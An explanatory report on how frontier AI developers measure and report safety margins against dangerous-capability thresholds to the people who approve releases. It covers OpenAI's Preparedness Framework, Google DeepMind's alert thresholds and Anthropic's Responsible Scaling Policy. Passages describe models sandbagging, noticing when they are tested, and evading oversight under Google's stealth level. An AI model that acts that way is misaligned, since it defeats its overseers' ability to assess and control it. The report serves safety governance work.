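# How AI Developers Report Safety Margins to the People Who Approve Releases

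## What a safety margin is and who receives it

Companies that build the most capable AI models decide whether to release a model by comparing it with limits they wrote down earlier. The usual limit is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A typical threshold is the ability to coach an amateur through making a known biological weapon. The safety margin is the distance between the model's assessed capability or risk and the threshold, after allowing for error in the assessment. A developer can release a model far below the threshold with ordinary protections, but a model that a rough test places just below it may be above it.

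Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an explainer from the AI governance research institute GovAI. Lawmakers have begun to build reporting duties on these policies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) starts from that trend and assesses twelve of the policies against 65 criteria borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

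Whoever approves a release works from other people's reports. The approver can weigh the distance to the threshold and the likely error if a report includes them, but has to trust the people who reached the verdict if it includes only that.

### From threat model to decision

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, follows the usual sequence in its release policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The policy begins with a threat model, an account of how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In biology and chemistry, one worry is that people without specialist skill could make known weapons. So the company sets a threshold, called High, at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help towards making such a weapon, compared with what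 they could do with the tools of 2021. A model reaches a higher threshold, called Critical, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it completes the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment.

Neither threshold is a number. OpenAI assesses a model by running automated tests on the stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release. It sets in advance an indicative threshold for each test, a score that suggests the model may have reached the capability threshold. For firmer evidence, it can use slower and more expensive studies, such as having human experts probe the model or outsiders run laboratory trials.

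A model that reaches the High level may not be released until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a capable model, such as refusals, monitoring, restricted access, and security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). At the Critical level, the requirement starts during development, and OpenAI's stated policy is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

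The company therefore makes two comparisons. It first compares the model's capability with the threshold. If the model is over the threshold, the company then compares the residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, with the level it considers acceptable. "Margin" usually refers to the first comparison, but the second can have a margin too. For each safeguard, OpenAI chooses a measure of efficacy and a level the safeguard should reach, and the safeguard can exceed that level by a little or a lot.

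### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given amount of harm may become. It takes its examples of risk thresholds from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, a risk threshold might limit the increase, in percentage points, in the likelihood that criminals use a system to cause a stated amount of economic damage.

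Risk thresholds are the more principled of the two, since the purpose of setting thresholds is to limit harm. Fixing a number beforehand also makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting whatever risk its latest model carries. But Koessler and colleagues regard current estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable, and they point out that a company that must stay below a risk figure has an incentive to produce a low one. They recommend defining risk thresholds anyway, using them to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding on a model.

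The same gap in capability can correspond to different levels of risk. Suppose a model scores ten points below the threshold on a test of weapons-related laboratory work. If those ten points cover the steps at which nearly every amateur fails, the danger stays small until a later model closes the gap, and then it rises sharply. If the difficulty is spread evenly across the steps, the model may already pose much of the danger. Telling these cases apart requires a risk model, which maps the paths from a capability to a harm. Koessler and colleagues want companies to develop risk models before they set capability thresholds.

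Developers have since moved some way towards estimating risk directly. Anthropic (2026) describes the Risk Reports it introduced that February as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, OpenAI reports that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. The framework treats a risk as serious if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses, but it does not set a maximum acceptable probability for such an incident, which a complete risk threshold would also need.

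### The forms a margin can take

After testing, a report can express the safety margin in several ways, which differ a good deal in what an approver can do with them.

The simplest safety margin is a gap in test scores, for example when a model scores 58% and the threshold is 70%. OpenAI's indicative thresholds make this possible because every automated test has a score and a preset threshold. But the gap measures only the distance to the indicative threshold, and how far that is from the real capability threshold is a separate judgement.

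A safety buffer is a gap deliberately left between an early warning level and the threshold, so that no model crosses the threshold between two assessments. The gap can be measured by how much training compute would have to grow before a model reached the threshold. Anthropic's early policy used a sixfold "scaling buffer" of this sort. In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic conceded that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. It had relied instead on observation and rough forecasts. The company thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but it allowed that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

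A safety margin can also be measured in time. A report might give the number of months before a successor model would cross the threshold at the current pace, or the length of task a model can complete, which is the measure the outside evaluator METR uses.

A probability is the most informative way to report a safety margin, if someone can defend it. "There is a 10% chance that this model is already over the threshold" combines the distance to the threshold and the error in the estimate into one figure, which an approver can weigh against the downsides of waiting.

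More often, developers describe the margin in words. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers the case where a model's capabilities "remain distant" from a critical level. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed lighter safeguards for models "sufficiently far away" from its thresholds. Words such as "low" or "distant" are useful for ranking cases, but a writer may use "distant" to mean two model generations while a reader takes it to mean two months.

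The simplest way to report a safety margin is to say only whether the model has reached a threshold. OpenAI had earlier thought that its model GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and in *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post, it concluded that the model meets that level. A verdict of this kind doesn't show how far the model is from the threshold.

### Margin against uncertainty

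Write *T* for the threshold and *x* for the model's measured value on the same scale. The margin is then

*M* = *T* − *x*

Let *U* stand for the uncertainty in the measurement. For a model that appears to be below the threshold, this is how much higher than *x* its true value could reasonably be. The useful quantity is the ratio *M*/*U*, which comes from the certification of nuclear weapons. A ratio above 1 means the model would still be below the threshold if its true value were higher than *x* by the full amount *U*. If the ratio is below 1, the model may be over the threshold even though its score is under it. The full safety margin, which allows for error, is *M* − *U*, and it is positive exactly when the ratio exceeds 1.

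An invented example shows why the ratio matters. A developer tests models on weapons-related troubleshooting and sets the threshold at 70% of questions correct. Models A and B both score 58%, so *M* is 12 points for each.

Model A answered 400 questions, so chance could plausibly make its measured score about 5 points too low (two standard errors). Its testers spent weeks improving the prompts and tools, and their last round of work added one point, so they allow one more point for improvements they have not found. Model B answered 50 questions, so chance could make its score about 14 points too low. Its testers used one simple prompt, and they know that the previous model gained 8 points when someone later built better tools for it.

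| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 70% | 70% |
| Measured score | 58% | 58% |
| Margin *M* | 12 points | 12 points |
| Error from chance | 5 points | 14 points |
| Allowance for untried methods | 1 point | 8 points |
| Uncertainty *U* | 6 points | 22 points |
| *M*/*U* | 2.0 | 0.55 |
| Highest plausible true score | 64% | 80% |

An approver who hears only that both models are 12 points below the threshold has no reason to treat them differently. An approver who also knows *U* can see that model A is 6 points below the threshold even on a pessimistic reading, and can release it as a below-threshold model. Model B could be 10 points above the threshold, so the approver should either require the safeguards that a model above it would need or send the model back for more testing.

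The kind of testing also matters. Running model B on 400 questions would reduce *U* to about 13 points, but the ratio would still fall just short of 1, because 8 of those points come from methods nobody has tried. If the testers then build the better tools and the score does rise by 8 points, to 66%, the margin will be 4 points against an uncertainty of about 6. Model B will look closer to the line than it did at the start, even though only the quality of the evidence has changed. A developer that tests more thoroughly may therefore report a smaller margin than one that tests less, so a large *M* on its own is weak evidence of safety.

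The ratio requires *T* and *x* to be on the same scale, but most thresholds in force are verbal descriptions involving novices and experts. Some parts of *U* also can't be quantified. The people who estimate *U* often work for the company that wants to release the model, so the worry about artificially low risk estimates applies here too. An approver can still ask about *U*, and an answer such as "We did not try fine-tuning" is useful even if nobody can convert it into points.

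OpenAI has a rule that serves some of the same purpose without arithmetic. In its governance framework, OpenAI commits to building "appropriate safety margins" into its decisions on residual risk (European rules define the term in their own way). As an example, it says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it, even without direct evidence. In the terms used here, the company treats a model as over the threshold whenever *M*/*U* might be below 1. The rule is cautious, but it relies heavily on the judgment of whoever decides what counts as ruling something out. Someone who thinks *U* is 6 points and someone who thinks it is 22 can apply the rule to the same score and reach opposite results.

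### Where the error comes from

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability in a test, through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more computing. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it will be for determined users. OpenAI tries to counter this by testing at the highest settings, with a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). It still treats any one-time result as a lower bound on the model's ability. Google likewise expects that outsiders may put significantly more effort into elicitation than its own testers do. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doubts that anyone will try much harder than Google itself, so it may also use its own record of speeding up that research as evidence.

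In its October 2024 review, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as drawing several answers and keeping the best, or prompting the model to reason step by step. The company judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. It also said that its internal Capability Report disclosed the gaps, so readers of that report received some information about *U*.

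The tests also measure the real danger only indirectly. To find out whether a model helps amateurs build a biological weapon, developers use proxy tests rather than having amateurs try to build one. Many of these are rule-out tests, on which a low score shows that a model is below a threshold but a high score does not show that it is above. For example, a model that fails a quiz on laboratory troubleshooting probably cannot coach a beginner through the work, but one that passes may still be no use to a beginner who lacks manual skill and the right reagents. Proxy tests can also understate the danger if they leave out a route to harm that a real attacker would take.

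Sampling error is the best understood of these. A test includes only some of the questions the testers could have asked, and a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

A test is saturated when models score at or near its maximum, so it can no longer separate a strong model from a much stronger one. On a rule-out test the problem starts sooner, once scores pass the rule-out line, because the result then does not show whether the real threshold is near or far. Developers then have to rely on judgement. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments more subjective than it would like.

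A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Adding more questions does not help, since the model can hold back on all of them. OpenAI gives its testers the choice of finding an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or replacing the measured result with a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without sandbagging. The second option amounts to adding *U* to *x* before comparing.

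The last source of error is ability gained after the test, when someone builds a better scaffold or fine-tunes the model, or the developer trains it further. OpenAI's policy covers changes such as opening a model to fine-tuning or releasing its weights, if they make the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable. Google reassesses a later version if it has gained enough ability to undermine the earlier case for accepting its risks. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, because a rushed schedule led to poor elicitation. The longer interval reduces errors from poor elicitation but leaves more time for models to gain ability between tests.

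Weak elicitation, sandbagging and later gains all leave a model's true capability higher than its measured capability. An approver who assumes the true capability is as likely to be below the score as above it will underestimate the risk.

### Who prepares the evidence and who decides

Companies do not publish most of their internal decision papers. Their policies set out what approvers are supposed to receive, but in any particular case approvers may have received more than this or less.

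OpenAI describes its path in the most detail. Its Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach when it published the governance framework in May 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by August. The company still used the two-level scale in November, when it rated a new model Critical and its predecessor High, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

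Under that framework, staff compile the results of the automated tests into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how a reader interprets them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. If the scores stayed under their indicative thresholds, it may conclude that the model is below High and recommend nothing further. A model that needs safeguards also gets a Safeguards Report. OpenAI wants this report to cover the ways severe harm could happen and the safeguard against each, evidence of how well the safeguards work, an assessment of residual risk, and any notable limitations of the information.

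The group only advises. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. Management appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision if necessary.

Neither report has to state a distance to the threshold. A member of the advisory group could calculate *M* for each automated test by subtracting the score from the preset line. *U* is harder to work out because the framework calls for limitations and observations, which can be described without numbers. The chief executive receives this information through the group, which must give management its recommendations, the applicable risks and its rationale, but can easily leave out a number. The governance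 framework partly remedies this by having OpenAI document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undo that justification. An approver who reads that list learns what could use up the margin, but not how large the margin is.

At Anthropic the main document is the Risk Report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective July) says these reports explain how capabilities, threat models and safeguards fit together, assess the overall level of risk, and set out whether the benefits of training or releasing the models justify it. That is closer to a risk estimate than to a distance from a capability threshold. The policy also no longer tries to specify in much detail beforehand which tests will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, so there is no fixed *T* to subtract from. Its recommendations for the industry are built around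 strong arguments for safety. The threshold for automated research is a partial exception, since one way to meet it is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, and a company could report how much of that doubling it thinks has already happened.

Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with some redactions and aims to have credible outsiders review them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that elects members of Anthropic's board. Anthropic says that in April 2026 the Trust gained regular briefings, the authority to request external review of a Risk Report, and the power to approve the choice of reviewers. The additions did not include a right to approve or stop a release. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer. A later version kept the post to help carry out the policy.

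The April 2026 version of Google's framework comes closest to requiring a measure of distance from a threshold. Google's testers run "early warning evaluations", partly to assess a model's "proximity" to a critical capability level, Google's term for its main thresholds. The framework does not specify how to express proximity, and Google concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. When a model has reached a critical level, staff prepare an assessment of residual risk and a safety case, a structured argument that the deployment is acceptably safe. An "appropriate governance function" then decides whether to accept the risk before release. The governance section refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures, but does not identify the members of that function.

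Google deems the risk from a model acceptable if the model has not reached a level, however close it is. A model just below the level should already have triggered a warning and a response plan, though.

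## Google: a warning level set below the critical level

Google sets a warning level somewhat below each critical capability level to identify models that are just short of it. The company tests whether a model has reached the warning level and treats the gap between the two levels as time to prepare safeguards. In principle, an approver only has to know whether the model has reached the warning level.

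### How the alarm works

Google sets its critical levels by tracing the main routes by which a model could contribute to severe harm. Each level is the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to do so. In version 3.1 of the framework, published in April 2026, a model reaches the cybersecurity level when it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google sets similar levels for weapons of mass destruction and for manipulating people. It sets two for AI research, one for substantially speeding up AI progress and one for automating the work of any of Google's own research teams at about the same cost.

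Before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, testers run the early warning evaluations. They give the model the tools and extra computing that outsiders would probably add, and compare the results with the alert threshold. Google sets this threshold "marginally earlier" than the critical level, at a point where a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The threshold can be a test score, or it can rest on expert opinion or other evidence.

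If a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, consult outside experts if needed, and write a response plan. Most plans will consist mainly of safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

The framework requires approval from the "appropriate governance function" when a model reaches a critical level or one of the lower "tracked" levels described below, but not when it has reached only the warning level.

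Google's reports on individual models give a little more detail about who approves releases. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, names the Responsibility and Safety Council as the body that made release decisions and reviewed the safety case. Three months later, the laboratory's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) attributed the approval only to "Google's internal decision making processes". Neither document states whether the papers given to the approvers showed how far the model was from any threshold.

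### How Google defined the buffer

In the first version of the framework, from May 2024, Google specified the size of the buffer. It aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model).

Effective compute combines model size, training data, algorithm quality and processing into one figure, using scaling laws, which are regular relationships between those quantities and a model's performance. If a developer doubles the processing and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold. Google estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger. That fits the common rule of thumb that processing grows roughly with model size multiplied by data. If size and data grow at the same rate, a sixfold rise multiplies each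 by the square root of six, or about 2.4.

Google also wanted to be confident that the alarm would go off at *K*/6 or earlier, where *K* is the effective compute at which its models would reach the critical level. If the alarm works as intended, a model that does not set it off has effective compute *c* below *K*/6. Google tests again by 6*c* at the latest, which is still below *K*, so the next test comes before any model reaches the critical level.

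The warning level only works if Google can estimate the critical level, *K*, which nobody observes until a model reaches it. Anthropic's sixfold buffer had the same weakness. A model that triggers the warning for the first time could be anywhere from just above *K*/6 to just below *K*.

The factor of six also allows only for growth between tests. A model that scores just under the alert threshold *A* may really be higher by the measurement uncertainty *U*, and its successors may gain a further amount *G* before the next test. A score below *A* is therefore reassuring only if the critical level *T* is far enough above it that *T* − *A* is at least *U* + *G*. In 2024 Google gave a figure for the interval between tests, which produces *G*, but not for *U*.

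In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced the sixfold interval with an intention to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional jump in capability. Under version 3.1, staff run general benchmarks on new versions of a model after a round of post-training, and use the results to decide whether it needs the full assessment. A decent reason for the change is that a dangerous skill may improve faster than effective compute would predict. However, outsiders have no way to check whether Google tests "regularly", whereas they could have roughly checked the sixfold rule using estimates of training compute.

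Google also removed numbers from its critical levels. In 2024 it illustrated the lower of its AI research levels with a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress. By August 2025 the example was a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress, and since that autumn Google has defined the level as progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In cybersecurity, it replaced a tenfold cut in attackers' costs with "sufficient uplift". Google DeepMind (2025) said the September 2025 revision sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. The new definitions may do that, but it is hard to say how far a model is from a level defined by terms such as "severe scale".

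Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels, which mark significant rather than severe harm. One covers weapons of mass destruction, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the stealth level when it is good enough at evading oversight and exploiting its surroundings that Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Tracked levels have no alert thresholds of their own, but they bring the governance review forward, because a model that reaches one needs a residual risk assessment and approval before an external release. The frontierrisk newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that Google never explains what separates significant from severe harm, and that it is unclear which tests would decide the stealth level. If the distance between a tracked level and the critical level above it is not stated,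 knowing that a model has reached the first gives little indication of how close it is to the second.

### What Google published about its models

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released in August 2025, is a reasoning model that explores several hypotheses in parallel. Gemini 3 Pro followed in November. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026), the model card for Gemini 3 Pro's successor, reports most of its safety results for the new model's Deep Think mode.

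| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Substantial uplift in some stages; alert reached, critical level undecided | Minimal uplift over web search; alert not reached | Accurate and actionable, but incomplete at critical stages; alert not reached |
| Cybersecurity | 4 of 12 hard tasks; alert reached | 11 of 12 hard tasks, 0 of 13 new ones; alert reached | Stronger than Gemini 3 Pro, no score given; alert reached |
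| Manipulation | Not yet a domain | No significant change from Gemini 2.5 Pro; alert not reached | Odds ratio up to 3.6 against non-AI material; alert not reached |
| AI research (human reference solution = 1) | 0.96; alert not reached | 1.04; alert not reached | 1.27; alert not reached |
| Stealth and situational awareness | 1 of 4 and 3 of 11 challenges; critical level not reached | 1 of 4 and 3 of 11 challenges; critical level not reached | Near 100% on three awareness challenges; alert not reached |

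Cybersecurity has the longest run of alerts, which began with Gemini 2.5 Pro and continued with each of the three models in the table. The hard tasks, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability, are at the level of an experienced professional. Google counts a task as solved if the model succeeds once in many attempts. When Deep Think solved 4 of the 12, Google argued that the model was below the critical level because it struggled with the tasks most like real attacks.

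Google could no longer make that argument for Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 11 (with better tools than earlier models had, so the scores are not strictly comparable). Google instead used 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks, from reconnaissance through a first break-in to a second. The model completed none of them. This is reasonable evidence that it was below the critical level, but weak evidence about how far below. If the challenges are treated as a random sample, a model able to complete one such attack in five would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time. A model that stalls at the last stage of every attack also scores the same zero as one that stalls at the first. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind reported a further increase in capability and the same conclusion, but gave no score.

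Google surveyed 15 experts, including eight of its own, who had tried to get help with weapons from Deep Think. They judged that the model gave substantially more help than web search with some parts of an attack. That judgment and the model's general capabilities were the two main reasons for the alert. Google did not publish the experts' estimates of how much the model would increase an attack's chance of success. It left open whether the model had reached the critical level and released it with additional safeguards. According to Google DeepMind, later analysis confirmed that the model had not reached that level.

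Gemini 3 Pro did not reach Google's warning level for weapons. Google said the model's answers lacked the novelty and detail that attackers with few resources would need, so the benefit was mostly saved time. Outside testers came closest to placing the model on a scale, rating its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second of four steps from minimal to catastrophic.

The AI research scores come from RE-Bench, a set of engineering tasks that take people several hours. Google ran five of the seven tasks and left out two that need internet access. It has not published the alert threshold, so readers can infer only that it is above 1.27, and only if Google set it on the RE-Bench scale. In November 2025, Google placed Gemini 3 Pro "substantially below" the threshold and argued that a model was unlikely to speed up AI progress meaningfully while its score on these tasks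 "remains low". Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score was better than the human reference solution's, which makes it hard to describe as low, and Google described the model only as "beneath" the threshold.

To test manipulation, Google had 610 people either talk with a chatbot or read flashcards, and measured changes in their beliefs and their willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro moved people more than the flashcards did on most measures, but no more than Gemini 2.5 Pro had. Google reported that the results "did not near" the alert thresholds. Google still treated stealth and situational awareness as exploratory, with no explicit criteria for accepting risk. It cleared Gemini 3.1 Pro in this area on the grounds that the model did well on some awareness challenges and inconsistently on others.

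None of these documents gives a numerical distance to a critical level. Google DeepMind says its verdicts include "a safety margin" to allow for the limits of its threat models and tests, but it does not give the margin's size. It also says it treats a model as possibly at a critical level when it cannot rule that out.

Gemini 4 Argon came closer to the thresholds than its predecessors. *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*, in The Indian Express, reports that Google introduced it on 30 September 2026 and gave it first to trusted cybersecurity partners. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the executive summary of the October safety report, in which Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons, or the tracked level for stealth. Alert thresholds exist to detect a model that is approaching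 a critical level, and Google already had a phrase for a model that may have reached one, "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (critical capability level). The summary combines the two wordings, so a reader can't tell whether Argon, before safeguards, was approaching these levels or may already have reached them.

For AI research, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) relies partly on a holistic assessment of work inside the company. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration, although it is automating some components with people still involved. thezvi complains that he often could not tell what the report's scores meant. He also notes that Argon recognises when it is being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. This adds an unknown amount to *U*.

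### Moving the alarm

Setting an alert threshold below the critical level leaves less to judge at release, because someone chooses the threshold beforehand, when less depends on the answer. If a model stays below the threshold, the approver knows that the safety margin is at least the gap between the two levels and doesn't have to estimate it. If a model reaches the threshold, the people who build safeguards have more time to prepare. Google DeepMind states the underlying assumption that when a model stays below an alert threshold, no model developed before the next regular test will reach the critical level.

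The warning level gives notice only once, when a model first reaches it. Google gave the same public verdict on cybersecurity for Deep Think, which solved a third of the hard tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro, which solved nearly all of them. After the warning, the verdict depended on whether experts thought the model had reached the critical level, and the yes-or-no signal could not help them decide. thezvi argues that such holistic judgements work in a company with a strong safety culture but fail completely in one that follows its procedures without commitment.

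The strongest argument for letting Google update an alert threshold is that an alert set too low goes off for every new model, so it carries no information and staff will learn to ignore it. The 13 simulated attacks gave Google some reason to think that its old hard tasks were well short of what a real attack requires. An alert that goes off when a model completes its first new challenge would give fresh notice. The framework also lets Google adjust the thresholds when progress is too fast for the buffer to be adequate, which would normally mean setting the alert to go off earlier.

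Before Google can move the warning level on the grounds that a model is "distant" from the critical level, it has to make a judgement about the margin, which the warning level was supposed to make unnecessary. Google makes this judgement after seeing the results, when it wants to release the model. The framework doesn't require a separate approver for the change or publication of the old and new thresholds.

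Suppose, hypothetically, that the alarm is at 60 points, the critical level is at 80, and a model scores 65. If Google then learns that the dangerous ability begins at 100, it can raise the critical level to 100 and the alarm to 80, which keeps the 20-point buffer. If it instead raises only the alarm, to 75, the buffer shrinks to 5 points. The model is now below the alarm in both cases, so someone told only "alert threshold not reached" cannot tell whether the buffer shrank.

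The weapons results are the closest public example, though Google did not present them as a use of this clause. Google revised the framework, including the definition of the critical level, between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. Deep Think reached the warning level in August, but Gemini 3 Pro did not in November, even though it did notably better on one test of biological laboratory work. Google DeepMind said the new framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", which may well be right if the model mainly saved people time. It also kept its safeguards in place, which limits the damage if the recalibration was a mistake. But Google has not published either threshold as a number, so outsiders have to take its word that the new one is better and not just laxer.

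Google could update its warning thresholds with fewer problems for the people who rely on them if it kept each old threshold on record beside the new one and reported how far past the old one the model was. In cybersecurity, it could also report how many stages of each simulated attack the model completed, which would distinguish a model that fails at the start from one that is a single stage short of finishing.

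## Anthropic, May 2025: Claude Opus 4 and a threshold that could not be ruled out

Anthropic began with a warning system much like Google's. After a year it replaced the fixed buffer with a rule that it would treat a model as over a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was well below that threshold. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under this rule, without having decided whether the model had reached the threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons.

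### The buffers of 2023 and 2024

Under its first policy, Anthropic tested for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It also tested every three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model without a new training run. It aimed to set the tests' warning threshold at one-sixth of the level it was worried about.

Let *K* be the effective compute at which a model would reach the dangerous level. A model that only just avoids setting off the alarm has slightly less than *K*/6. The next test comes after a fourfold increase, at about 4*K*/6, or two thirds of *K*. Effective compute can then grow by a factor of 1.5 before it reaches *K*, which gives staff time to run the tests and read the results. Google's first framework used six for both the margin and the testing interval, so it left no such time in the worst case.

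Anthropic intended the scheme to keep it from training a model whose risks it was unprepared to handle. If the scheme worked, Anthropic would train a model that barely set off the alarm while still slightly below the real threshold, then pause until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic could replace an alarm that proved too cautious, but only after confirming that the model was not close to being dangerous and amending the policy with the board's approval.

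In its first policy, Anthropic also promised that before each training run, staff would forecast the new model's capabilities, including the likelihood that it would reach the next level of danger, to inform executives or the board. Later versions did not include this promise. Such a forecast expresses a safety margin as a probability, although Anthropic stressed that the forecasts were not hard commitments.

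In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the policy. Besides the weak elicitation and the missing buffer described earlier, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage may have required an update. Anthropic argued in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that none of this created more than minimal risk, partly because its tests still showed that its models were "sufficiently far from the thresholds".

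The argument is convincing for the three days but less so for the buffer. A test not designed to measure a sixfold gap can show that a model fails at a dangerous task, but not whether the model is a factor of six or a factor of two away from succeeding. The fourfold interval between tests was safe only if the buffer was larger than fourfold. If the buffer was actually threefold, a model could pass one test and be a third beyond *K* by the next.

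The revised policy dropped the figure of six because Anthropic could not confidently predict how large the buffer should be. It kept the fourfold interval and extended the three-month one to six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them.

From then on, staff had to make an affirmative case, in a document called the Capability Report, that the threshold was "sufficiently far away". The case had four parts. Staff had to map the likely routes to harm and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. They also had to show that people with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results from it. Finally, they had to forecast informally how much further training and elicitation would raise the scores before the next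 full round of tests. The last two parts cover the allowances a safety margin needs for untried methods and for growth between tests. But Anthropic did not say how large a gap would count as sufficient.

If staff could not make the case that the model was below the threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had passed it. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in May 2024, had already set out this principle. In a footnote to the October policy, the company warned that there might be a substantial period when it could not rule out the risk even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold, as later happened with Opus 4.

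### What the company expected in February 2025

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Every model it had released by early 2025 used the baseline protections, ASL-2. The next level, ASL-3, is meant to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and to stop most non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights.

A model needs ASL-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic compares this help with what the same people could do using the online resources of 2023. It assumes they have funding and up to a year, but start without specialist expertise.

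Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 with ASL-2 protections. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* states that Anthropic was confident the model was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds. However, Anthropic had seen some uplift when people tried weapons-related proxy tasks with the model's help, and it saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

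Together, these two statements suggest that "sufficiently far" meant far enough to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ordinary protections, but with a good chance that a single new model would close the gap. The next models arrived three months later. The forecast is more useful to an approver than the verdict because it gives the distance in model generations and a rough likelihood. However, the word "substantial" is vague and could mean 20% or 70%.

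Based on the forecast, Anthropic decided after the February release to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they became necessary, and it expected to need practice running them.

The card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also shows how evidence reached the approvers. The Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, wrote the Capability Report, and the Alignment Stress Testing team independently critiqued it. The first results were hard to interpret, so the two teams went through several rounds of argument before sending the final report and critique to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the decision.

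Testers had examined six snapshots of the model from different stages of training. Some were better at weapons-related tasks and others at hacking or autonomous work. The report for the approvers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust gave the highest score any snapshot achieved. The public card gave the final model's scores unless it stated otherwise. An approver may therefore have seen a smaller margin than a reader of the public card, and the difference would have served as an unstated allowance for error.

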